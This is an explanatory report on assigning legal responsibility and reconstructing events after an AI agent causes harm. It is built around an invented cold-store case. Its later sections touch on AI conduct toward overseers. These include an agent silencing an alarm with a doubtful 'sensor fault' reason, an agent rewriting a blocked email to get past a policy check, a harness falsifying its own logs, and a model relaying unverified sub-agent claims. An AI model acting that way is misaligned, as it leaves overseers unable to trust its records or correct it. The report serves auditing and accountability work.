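# Establishing who knew and who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm

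## The agent, its permissions and the legal questions after a harm

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through other systems, such as sending email, moving money or changing a building's settings. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) uses the example of online fraud, where a chatbot can give instructions for a phishing campaign but an agent can carry it out. Businesses already use agents to write code, answer customers and automate office work. An agent can cause a loss that nobody chose or foresaw, and someone must then work out what it did, which person or company is responsible, and whether the surviving records can prove it.

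### How an agent works

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text that can interpret instructions and write plans. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the other components as written instructions that fix the agent's role, a memory, tools, controls and logging. A tool is a connection that lets the model act outside itself, such as by searching the web or writing to a database. Many tools need credentials, which are passwords or digital keys that the other system checks before accepting a request.

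In Kolt's example, a traveller gives an agent the goal of arranging an overseas holiday. The model breaks the goal into smaller tasks (choose a destination, find flights, book rooms, arrange a visa) and picks a first step. It then writes a request to a tool, perhaps a flight search. Ordinary software passes the request on, and the model receives the results as text. The model uses them to pick its next step, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal or something stops it. A one-sentence goal may lead to dozens of requests, some of which spend money. Someone can later retrace the agent's steps if the system keeps an action log, a time-stamped record of what the agent received, which tools it called and what came back.

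### How people set its permissions

A permission is what the company using the agent has allowed it to do. IMDA separates two things that people adjust when they set permissions. One is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and its rights over them: an agent that can only read a database cannot damage it, and an agent that can write to it can. The other is how freely the agent decides on its own course. A company can hand it a detailed procedure to follow or tell it to use its own judgment, and can involve people more or less closely. IMDA describes four levels of involvement:

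- A human reviews and approves every action.
- The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and a human can take over at any time.
- The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.
- The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

Companies mix these levels within one system. IMDA reports that Dayos, an automation firm, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include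 security changes.

An agent can often do more than anyone has permitted. A company can forbid an action in the written instructions or remove the tool that makes the action possible. IMDA prefers removal, because the model may fail to follow an instruction but cannot call a tool it does not have. The difference between ability and permission also affects how IMDA classifies failures. Booking an appointment for the wrong date is an erroneous action, while skipping a human approval required by company policy is an unauthorised one.

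Users usually give an agent general permissions in advance, which causes trouble later. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for liability rules, uses the example of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that activates on a schedule and acts across several messaging channels. According to the paper, a single permissions prompt at setup does little once such an agent has been acting for some time. It is also unclear how much a general permission covers. Suppose a user turns on a setting to "send replies autonomously" and the agent invents a defamatory allegation about a third party and sends it. The paper would still treat the design as defective unless the system had given the user a specific warning, limited the permission or checked again before sending the allegation. But a court could count an informed choice to relax control against the user when dividing the blame.

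### Why nobody may have chosen the harmful step

Three roles recur in these disputes. The developer builds the model or the agent software, the deployer puts the agent to work, and the user gives it a task. One company can fill all three roles, but a supply chain can also involve many more companies. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives an example in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). It describes a medical diagnosis system in which one firm trains the general model, another adapts it, a specialist prepares the data, a software house builds the surrounding program, and a healthcare provider uses the finished system on patients.

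The developer, the deployer and the user each make decisions, but perhaps not the one that caused the harm. The developer may not know which building or business its software will run. The deployer approves categories of action rather than each action, and the user states an outcome. An agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). Its user may therefore not foresee a particular decision, but can often foresee the steps that the task obviously requires. When the agent delegates, people are even further removed from the decisions it sets in motion. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes commercial tools in which a single instruction starts teams of sub-agents that act without waiting for the user's confirmation.

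There is also reason to expect harmful steps even when an agent works well and no one misbehaves, because people who write goals leave things out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Kolt quotes, calls this one of the most common patterns of failure, in which the designer omits something that matters and the system finds a solution that pushes the omitted thing to an extreme. If the goal measures only profit, any sacrifice of customer safety that adds a little profit improves the agent's score.

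*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that deployers know, or ought to know, that agents can cause harm by exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, because agents have already done so in published incidents. On that view, the harm can be legally foreseeable, and the deployer answerable for it, even if the deployer did not foresee the agent's particular step.

### A person or a company must answer

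The injured party cannot sue the agent because AI systems lack legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and owe obligations, to own property and to be a party to a lawsuit. Human beings and companies have it. The Law Commission says that in England and Wales, since nobody can sue or prosecute the system, a claimant or prosecutor has to find a natural person or a company to hold accountable. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July 2026, is a statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body whose views do not bind courts. It addresses unintended harm. The statement also treats AI as lacking legal personality, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, who was a member of the expert group behind the statement.

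The position is the same in American law. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US common law, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". An AI agent is therefore not a legal agent (a person or company with legal power to act for another), although some scholars would treat it as one. Several states have gone further and passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and bills were pending in at least five more states by June 2026, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), a Regulatory Review essay that calls such laws premature.

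In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian tribunal decision cited in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument.

The Law Commission discusses giving some AI systems their own legal personality. That could fill what it calls "liability gaps", cases in which an AI system causes harm and no person is liable. It could also encourage innovation by separating developers from liability. The main objection is closely related, since developers might use the system as a shield. A system would also need its own money to pay any damages awarded against it. The Commission doubts that any present system is advanced enough to warrant the change. It also points out that people already suffer plenty of harm for which nobody is liable, so a gap needs filling only if it defeats the purposes for which courts impose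 liability.

### The cold-store case

The following case is invented. Its facts and figures stay fixed, so that the competing legal answers can be tried on the same events.

Northgate, a Delaware company, uses an AI agent to run the building systems of a cold store for the store's owner. Northgate is the deployer and, because it set the agent's goal of cutting energy costs, also the user. The agent may change temperatures and silence alarms without anyone's approval. A medicines wholesaler keeps stock in the store but has no contract with Northgate.

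| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 09:10 | The wholesaler emails that its stock must stay below 5 °C. Only the agent reads that mailbox. |
| 13:00 | The agent raises the temperature setting from 3 °C to 7 °C. |
| 13:20 to 13:39 | The action log is blank. |
| 13:51 | The agent silences an alarm, giving the reason "sensor fault". |

The wholesaler lost stock worth $2.4 million. In the previous three months, the agent had silenced two similar alarms. Northgate's operations manager knew about both, but the risk report to the board listed "no incidents". The wholesaler had its own temperature sensor in the store but did not monitor it.

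Nobody at Northgate decided to warm the medicines. The goal covered energy but not the stock, and the only message containing the missing limit went to a mailbox that no human read.

### Five questions that people run together

There are at least five questions about who is responsible for a loss like this, though the people involved tend to treat them as one. The answer to one seldom settles the next.

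What happened is a question of fact. An investigator has to establish which messages reached the model, which tools it called, and how the temperature in the cold store then changed. This includes checking whether the model's input at 13:00 contained the 09:10 email. Causation is also a question of fact, and courts usually test it by asking whether the loss would have occurred but for the conduct. If the stock had already spoiled overnight, changing the setting did not cause the loss, even if the change looks reckless.

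Whose act it was depends on law as well as fact. Software changed the setting, but software cannot be a defendant, so a court needs a rule that connects the change to someone who can. Rules of *attribution* treat an act or a state of mind as a company's own. A company can also be held responsible through vicarious liability, which makes one person answer for another's wrong because of their relationship, most often employment. Whittaker reports the Taskforce's view that no one can be vicariously liable for the AI system itself, since it is not a person who can commit a wrong. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who acts wrongfully while using AI. For Northgate, the operations manager's conduct is therefore a separate matter from the agent's.

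It is hard to establish who knew what at the cold store because the information was scattered. The temperature limit was in the agent's mailbox, the manager had the history of silenced alarms, and the directors had been told in a report that there was nothing to worry about. Some civil claims and most crimes require a particular state of mind, and the Law Commission stresses that courts look for it in the relevant person and not in the AI system. Existing law does not settle how to treat information that only software received.

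A party can be at fault without having known about a danger, and knowing about it does not by itself establish fault. A person is negligent when they owe someone a duty to take reasonable care, fail to take it, and so cause that person foreseeable harm. A court could therefore find that Northgate was careless in leaving the mailbox to the agent without finding that it knew about the 5 °C limit. Negligence matters especially here because the wholesaler has no contract with Northgate. Whittaker writes that contracts normally settle who bears a loss within an AI supply chain, and that negligence is the main route to compensation where there is no contract. The question of reasonable care also applies to the wholesaler, which had a working means of noticing the rise in temperature if it had looked.

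Some claims rest on strict liability, which does not depend on the defendant's carelessness or knowledge. The usual example is a manufacturer's liability for a defective product that injures someone. The claimant still has to show what happened and that it caused the loss.

The other legal questions also depend on what each party can prove. In a civil case, the claimant must normally prove each disputed element on the balance of probabilities (in American terms, by a preponderance of the evidence), which means the court must find it more likely than not. Prosecutors must meet a higher standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. A true claim can fail even under the civil standard. Northgate's log has a 19-minute gap between the change of setting and the silenced alarm. If the wholesaler's case depends on something the agent received or did in that time, the wholesaler will have to prove it from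 some other record.

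## Preserving the records and rebuilding what the agent did

The wholesaler's case may depend on records already scheduled for automatic deletion, so investigators first stop the deletion. They then freeze the agent's configuration, collect the records, align their timestamps, build a timeline and check it against systems that the agent did not control. They can ask which step in the timeline caused the loss only after checking it.

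### Stopping deletion and freezing the configuration

More than one company usually holds records of an agent's work. Northgate has some, but the firm that hosts the model, the email provider and the supplier of the cold store's controls may have others, and each deletes on its own schedule. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, an August 2026 tutorial on AI evidence, contrasts logs kept for 30 days with logs kept for 400. Under a 30-day schedule, the records of the two earlier alarms that Northgate's agent silenced could already be gone. Northgate should switch off deletion in its own systems on the first day and ask the other companies in writing to do the same, but it can only do this if it knows where the logs are. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover a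 particular AI system.

The configuration is everything that shaped the agent's behaviour on the day: its instructions, tools, permissions, memory, settings and model version. Someone has to copy it before engineers repair the fault, which they will want to do at once, because the repair may overwrite what an investigator needs. Withdrawing an agent's credentials is a safer way to stop it than uninstalling it, because the agent can no longer change a temperature or delete an email, but its files stay in place. Whoever makes the copies should note the time and compute a hash of each file, a short code that will no longer match if anyone changes the file.

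### The records to collect

| Record | What it shows | At the cold store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written instructions | The goal and limits that people gave the agent | An energy goal with no limit for the stock |
| Permission grants and credentials | Who allowed which actions, from what date, and which digital key each request used | Who let the agent silence alarms without approval |
| Action log | What the agent received, which tools it called and what came back | The 13:00 change, the blank period and the 13:51 silencing |
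| Model inputs, including memory and fetched documents | The text available to the model when it chose a step | Whether the input at 13:00 contained the 09:10 email |
| Model and software version | Which system made the choice | Whether an update came shortly before the loss |
| Human approvals | Who approved an action, and when | Neither action needed approval |
| Monitoring alerts | What the warning systems detected and who received the warning | The 13:51 alarm and the two earlier ones |
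| Logs of outside services | What reached other systems, in records that the agent did not write | The mail server, the temperature controller and the wholesaler's sensor |

What investigators can learn from these records depends on choices that engineers made long before the loss, usually to save money or make debugging easier. A model essay in ComplexDiscovery's tutorial describes several of these choices. A log may show that the agent called a tool but omit the details of the call and the reply. It may keep only one request in 100, which is reasonable for measuring performance but useless if the request that matters was not kept. It may store a hash instead of the prompt (the text that goes into the model), so an investigator can confirm a suspected text but cannot recover an unknown one. It may also identify the service that responded but not the model version.

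Records often show less of what people did than of what the software did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors but miss breakdowns in delegation and oversight, which underlie many serious failures. An organisation chart does not fill this gap. IAPP would look for a named reviewer, that person's authority, the event that should make them intervene, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

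In *Agentic AI as Evidence*, Riper (2026) accepts questioning the agent only as a way to find logs, prompts and approvals, because its answer may be an invention or a rationalisation after the fact. The same caution applies to the words "sensor fault" in Northgate's log. Riper's own questions include who configured the agent's authority, what data it could reach at the time and whether anyone can replay its actions.

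### What the EU AI Act requires businesses to log

The EU AI Act sets logging duties for the systems that it classes as high-risk, but those duties have not started yet. There are three:

- Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Under Article 19, the provider (broadly, the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name) must keep the logs that are under its control.
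- Under Article 26(6), the deployer must keep the logs that are under its own control.

Providers and deployers must both keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. The rules are much less definite about what the logs must contain. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logging of events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and the deployer's own monitoring. It lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result, so a developer could comply without storing every prompt.

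Businesses had been preparing for the duties to apply from 2 August 2026, but the "Digital Omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), came into force days before that date and postponed them. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III of the Act, which include AI for employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI within the regulated products that Annex I covers. A system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

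Even after those dates, an agent like Northgate's might fall outside the duties if it ran a cold store in the EU. A system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component, but the Omnibus excludes systems intended solely for functions such as performance optimisation or automation from that category. An agent that cuts energy costs fits this exclusion fairly well, though someone could argue that its power over alarms makes it a safety component. Northgate would still have reason to keep its logs, because a court can penalise a party that loses evidence whether or not the AI Act applies.

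### Aligning the clocks and building the timeline

Every system stamps its entries with its own clock, and the clocks may disagree. An investigator first converts all times to one time zone, since a mail server may use UTC (the international reference time) while a building controller uses local time. The investigator then finds an event that two systems recorded. Suppose the agent's log has the command to raise the temperature at 13:00, and the controller's history has the same command arriving at 13:04. If delivery took only a second or two, the controller's clock is four minutes ahead of the agent's, and the investigator subtracts four minutes from the controller's other entries. Another shared event, such as the silencing of the alarm, shows whether the difference stayed constant.

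The four-minute correction moves a controller entry stamped 13:41 to 13:37, a time when the agent's log is blank. The investigator should keep the original times beside the corrected ones, and should not say which of two events came first if the gap between them is smaller than the possible error.

A working timeline for the cold store also needs a row that no one has yet been able to date.

| Time | Event | Check outside the agent's control | Still open |
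| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:10 | The wholesaler's email arrives | Mail server's delivery record; wholesaler's sent mail | Whether the text reached the model before 13:00 |
| 13:00 | The agent raises the setting from 3 °C to 7 °C | Controller's own history | What the model's input contained |
| 13:20 to 13:39 | The action log is blank | Controller's history; sign-in records; the model host's request records | Whether the agent was working |
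| 13:51 | The agent silences an alarm as a "sensor fault" | Alarm system's history; wholesaler's sensor | Whether any sensor was faulty |
| Unknown | The stock passes 5 °C | Wholesaler's sensor, if it stored readings | Whether this came before or after 13:00 |

The wholesaler's sensor may be the most useful item in the table, because neither the agent nor Northgate ran it. If its readings show the store warming before 13:51, the "sensor fault" explanation becomes hard to believe. The readings may also show whether the stock had already passed 5 °C before 13:00. The model host's records would show whether the agent was still sending requests during the blank period. If it was, the logging failed while the agent kept running. A separate inquiry would have to establish whether someone removed the entries.

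### Finding the step that made the difference

Researchers who study agent failures apply a but-for test to single steps. They take a failed run, correct one step, leave the earlier steps unchanged and let the run continue from there. If the run now succeeds, that step was a decisive error. More than one step may meet this test, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows the usual practice of choosing the earliest. That is a convention for scoring software, and courts need not adopt it.

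At the cold store, the 13:00 change and the silencing of the alarm can both pass the test. The change passes if the stock would have survived at 3 °C, and the silencing passes only if someone would have responded to the alarm in time to save the stock.

An earlier error may also have led to the 13:00 change. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) separates the step that introduces an error from the steps that carry it forward. In its example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. An agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. If Northgate's agent read the email at 09:10 but saved the limit to its memory as 8 °C, the mistake dates from the morning, and the 13:00 change followed from it.

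The test breaks down in three situations, which are easiest to see with some changes to the facts:

- **Two sufficient causes.** The cooling unit also breaks down at 13:00, and the breakdown alone would have ruined the stock. Correcting either event leaves the loss in place, so the test clears both.
- **A cause overtaken by another.** Someone switches the cooling off that evening, after the stock has already spoiled. Without the 13:00 change, the evening shutdown would have spoiled it instead. The test therefore clears the change that did the damage.
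- **An omission.** Nobody checks the mailbox. The log has no step to correct, and countless people failed to check it. The test needs a rule about who should have acted before it can give an answer.

### Why a rerun may not reproduce the event

Rerunning the agent is the obvious way to apply the test, but a language model may not do the same thing twice. Systems commonly pick each word partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, a server that handles several requests together may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and can change which word the model picks. The host may also have replaced the model since the original run. The agent's surroundings have changed too, so a fair rerun needs the mailbox, memory and sensor readings as they were at 13:00.

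*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) lists the requirements for an exact rerun: a fixed copy of the model, fixed random seeds (the starting values for the random choices), the same versions of every tool, and an otherwise idle server that performs one rerun at a time. A company that rents its model from a host will rarely have all of this, but it can rerun the original and corrected versions many times and compare how often the harm follows. Under the paper's formula, with *n* reruns of each version and an accepted error rate *α*, the difference between the two rates must exceed the smallest effect that counts by at least 2√(ln(4/*α*)/2*n*). At an error rate of 5%, that margin is about 30 percentage points for 100 reruns of each version and about 9 points for 1,000.

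Northgate could use this method to test whether a written limit would have helped. Suppose the agent raises the setting to 7 °C in 80 of 100 reruns with its real instructions, and in 40 of 100 when the instructions include the 5 °C limit. The difference of 40 percentage points exceeds the margin by 10. The 20 reruns in which the agent left the setting alone do not cast doubt on the log as evidence of what it did that day, because reruns measure only what the system tends to do.

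### Grading several causes: the Audita system

Du and Chen built Audita for groups of AI agents and robots whose owners may later blame one another. It pairs a record that is hard to falsify with a method for grading causes, and works in seven steps:

1. Every participant signs each message with a digital key, cites the earlier messages that it acts on, and states the effect that the message should have. A recorder stores the messages in sealed batches.
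2. After an incident, the software checks the signatures, citations and seals. It sorts the messages into certified, suspect and missing, and bases its findings on the certified ones.
3. An operator defines the harm as a condition that became true at some moment, such as "the stock is above 5 °C". The software follows the citations back from that moment.
4. It drops any command whose effect never reached the harm. This deals with overtaken causes.
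5. It grades the remaining causes.
6. It reruns events without each proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.
7. It checks each participant against a list of duties that people registered in advance. A participant is culpable only if it broke a duty and also contributed to the harm.

The grade is *ρ* = 1/(|*X*| + |*W*|), where |*X*| is the number of items in a minimal set whose removal would have prevented the harm, and |*W*| is the number of other facts that the calculation has to keep as they were. A single step whose removal would have saved the stock scores 1. If either of two causes was enough on its own to cause the loss, only removing both would have saved the stock, so each scores ½. Audita treats an omission, the absence of a required act, as an item it can remove. On the type of incident that Du and Chen tested, the method identifies the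 same causes as the NESS test from tort law, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm.

These grades are not shares of the blame, so nobody could use them to divide up the $2.4 million. If the 13:00 change and someone's failure to make a required check of the mailbox were both necessary for the loss, each scores 1.

Du and Chen tested Audita on two kinds of failure. One came from a team of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems, where the researchers planted most of the faults. The other came from CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents modelled on 42 public accident records. The score is the distance between the grades a method reported and the true grades, so lower is better.

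| Method | Mathematics team | Simulated accidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A language model reads the whole log and names a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Software corrects one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values, which average each participant's contribution over all combinations | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita that never saw the correct answers to the mathematics problems scored 0.159. In 138 of the 145 harmful incidents in the mathematics test, the agent that made the error shared responsibility with the agent that was supposed to combine the answers properly, so a search for one culprit can miss a responsible agent.

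Audita's perfect score on simulated accidents shows that the software applies its theory of causation correctly, because Du and Chen calculated the true grades from the same theory, in a simulator that always behaves the same way. It does not show whether a judge would accept the theory. The list of duties matters just as much as the theory. When Du and Chen changed only the duties, the finding on culpability reversed in 69.8% of cases. They have not yet tried the system on physical robots or in a working business. Audita also misses anything that participants arrange outside the recorded channel. When 31% of the coordination moved elsewhere, some of the responsibility disappeared from its findings, although it did not shift the blame to anyone else.

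### How well software finds the faulty step in an ordinary log

Northgate had not installed anything like Audita before the loss. Its investigators have an ordinary log, and they may want an AI model to read it and name the faulty step. Researchers have been measuring how well this works since the Who&When benchmark appeared in 2025. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes the benchmark as 184 failed runs from two multi-agent systems built on GPT-4o, each labeled with its first decisive error. Du and Chen report that the best methods at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. The first figure is higher partly because an answer can name the right agent but the wrong step, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. Audita lost its advantage on these logs, which nobody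 can rerun. It found the right agent in 40.8% of runs and the right step in 32.1%, roughly the same as language models that only read the log.

A larger benchmark from 2026, Who&When Pro, has more reliable labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, leaving 12,326 failures with a known cause. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested three models on 311 of these runs, all from an agent playing a text game. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. Stronger models may do better.

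Much higher scores can be misleading. Xu and Gao found that a simple program could pick out the faulty step in all 311 runs using only the wording of each step, without comparing steps, because the inserted errors had left traces in the wording. Small models trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error.

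Failures that arise naturally are closer to what an investigator faces than errors inserted for a test. Xu and Gao also used a benchmark called AFTraj, which includes 55 natural failures and shows each run one turn at a time. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty turn in 54.5% of them. A program that read only the words of the current turn found it in 20.0%, compared with 65.7% for inserted errors. A vendor who advertises near-perfect accuracy should have to say whether the test used natural failures or inserted errors.

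Better methods help somewhat. Where one step relies on another, BLADE checks whether the later step used the information faithfully. On 1,228 failed runs, it found the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a single reading of the whole log did, depending on the test set. Fuller records may help too. Who&When has only the output of each step, while a benchmark called TraceElephant also keeps the text that the agent was given at the time, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). In the cold store case, a record of that text would show whether the email was in the model's input at 13:00.

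With results like these, investigators can use a model to suggest which steps to check by hand, but should not treat its answer as a finding. They should also expect it to name a culprit even when there is none. Du and Chen's language-model judges did so in all 300 simulated incidents that had no culprit, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Real failures do not always come from the agent either. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* excluded 12 of 100 failed runs in another collection because the agent's behaviour had not caused them. A model that reads Northgate's action log can choose only among the steps in it, and the log omits everything that happened between 13:20 and 13:39, as well as Northgate's decision to leave the mailbox to the agent.

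## What a log proves and what it leaves open

Northgate's action log records a temperature change and a silenced alarm, and is blank for 19 minutes in between. Its reliability depends on four properties. A log can have some and lack others, so an investigator has to test each separately.

| Property | Question | Test | Sign that it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Did the log capture every action, including those of sub-agents and outside tools? | Match the log, in both directions, with a record that the agent's software did not write | An outside record shows an action that the log lacks |
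| Integrity | Has anyone changed the entries since? | Recompute the hashes and compare the latest with a copy that an outsider holds | A hash does not match, a number is missing, or no outsider holds a copy |
| Identity | Which agent acted, and under whose credentials? | Trace each entry to one agent, one credential and one person who authorised it | Several users share an account, or a sub-agent's action has no recorded origin |
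| Explanation | Does the record show why the agent acted? | Compare the stated reason with the model's input and with outside facts | Nothing in the input supports the reason |

### Completeness

Most agent logs come from the harness, the software that runs the model, passes its requests to tools and records what happens. Often only the harness writes to the log, so if it leaves something out, nothing in the log reveals the omission. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding. When the model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Every entry in the resulting log is true, and the log looks complete. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 logs in one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. The researchers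 noticed only because they had kept a separate record of the traffic between harness and model.

Checking a log against a second record reveals tampering far more reliably than reading the log carefully. Dai and colleagues removed, rewrote or invented one item in each of 115 logs, then asked people and AI models to identify the altered logs. The best model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the untouched ones. The human panel, by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%. On a new set of runs, under rules fixed in advance, software that compared each log with an outside ledger caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks that the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

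*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows why a log and an independent record have to be checked against each other in both directions. In a hypothetical case, a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders, and every such email must pass through a mail gateway. The agent's log lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four. Looking up each of the gateway's emails in the log reveals the missing entry, and looking up each logged email in the gateway's records would reveal a fabricated one. The missing entry does not prove that the agent hid anything, because the agent may have used a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account.

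A log cannot show that it is complete. Zhao proves this by imagining two versions of events. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval, and its software fails to record it. The log is identical in both versions, so nobody can tell from the log alone which one happened. A claim such as "a person approves every email" is easier to disprove than to prove. One reliably recorded exception disproves it, as long as the record of approvals is complete. To prove it, the firm needs evidence that would have exposed any exception. If the record that would settle the matter no longer exists, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor reports the loss as a separate failing.

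Retries and sub-agents are easy to miss. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and sends it after a human approves the new version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent worked normally or was trying to get round the check. When an agent delegates a job to a sub-agent, the main agent's log may contain only the sub-agent's report that it finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Because the logged report proves only that the main agent received it, an auditor has to check the sub-agent's own log, or the system it acted on, to establish whether the work was done.

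### Integrity

Engineers protect entries against later changes with a hash chain. In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry has a number, the hash of the entry before it and a hash of its own. The software computes the hash of entry *n* as

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, content of entry *n*)

where SHA-256 is a standard function for computing hashes. Suppose that Northgate's log worked this way and held three entries, including a routine reading at 13:10. The hashes here are made up and shortened to four characters.

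| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13:00, raises setting to 7 °C | 0000 | 4c1f |
| 2 | 13:10, reads store temperature | 4c1f | b72a |
| 3 | 13:51, silences alarm, "sensor fault" | b72a | 09de |

If someone later changes 7 °C to 4 °C in entry 1, the hash of that entry becomes, say, e830. Entry 2 still contains the old hash, 4c1f, so the two no longer match. If someone deletes entry 2 instead, the entry numbers jump from 1 to 3, and entry 3 contains a hash that matches no remaining entry.

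A person who controls the whole file can recompute every hash after the change, and the rebuilt chain will pass the check. An outside timestamp makes such a rewrite detectable. Suppose that at 14:00 Northgate sends the latest hash, 09de, to an independent service, which stores it with the time. A chain rebuilt at 15:00 will end in a different hash. But the timestamp shows only that the entries existed in that form by 14:00, so it cannot expose a change made at 13:55. A company that sends its hash once a day has up to a day to rewrite entries unnoticed. Digital signatures have a similar weakness if Northgate holds the signing key, because it can sign a rewritten log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a protected log within the operator's own systems still depends on trust in the operator.

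Neither a hash chain nor a timestamp proves that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its logs as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs because the harness had computed the hashes from the false entries. An outside timestamp would also have matched. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a system that combines hash chains with outside anchoring, but it expressly does not aim to guarantee a complete log. The system protects the events that reach the recorder, and some may never reach it.

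The *aiAuthZ* design erases the detailed contents of old log entries when the retention period ends but keeps their hashes, so the hash chain still passes verification. An investigator could then prove that a decision was made and what the outcome was, but could not recover the erased text.

This protection adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report on a tool that checks each action before it runs and writes signed, chained records. Its median delay is 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

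### Identity

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises compliance guidance under which each log entry should identify the agent, the person who authorised it, the data involved, the operation and the result of any policy check. The software should record these details at the time of the operation, because anyone who adds them later has to reconstruct them.

A shared account is the most obvious obstacle. In Zhao's case, it is why the fourth email has no known sender. The same problem would arise at the cold store if the operations manager and the agent shared a login for the alarm system. The system's history would show that the login was used to silence the alarm at 13:51, but the investigator would need other evidence, such as a record of the device or program that connected, to establish who or what had used it.

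Delegation makes the origin of an action harder to find. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which then calls an outside service through another company's add-on. The log records the call but not the request that led to it, so an investigator can identify the software that made the call and still not know who set the task. This information is hard to recover afterwards. One experimental method hides statistical signals in each agent's wording as it writes. When the researchers removed all the agents' names, the method identified the right agent only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives.

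Log entries about people have limits too. In Zhao's case, the agent's chat window records that a named user confirmed an email, which shows that someone clicked a button under that user's account. ComplexDiscovery notes that a log may record the approver's name and the time of approval but not how long the request was on the approver's screen. Such a log cannot show whether the approver considered the request. Even reliable technical identification does not settle legal responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that current protocols can show that an agent existed and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

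### Explanation: the reasoning trace

Investigators should distinguish three kinds of evidence they may find about why an agent acted. The first is a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a task before acting. The second is any account the agent gives of its actions afterwards. The third comes from examining the model's internal calculations, which researchers with access to the model can sometimes do.

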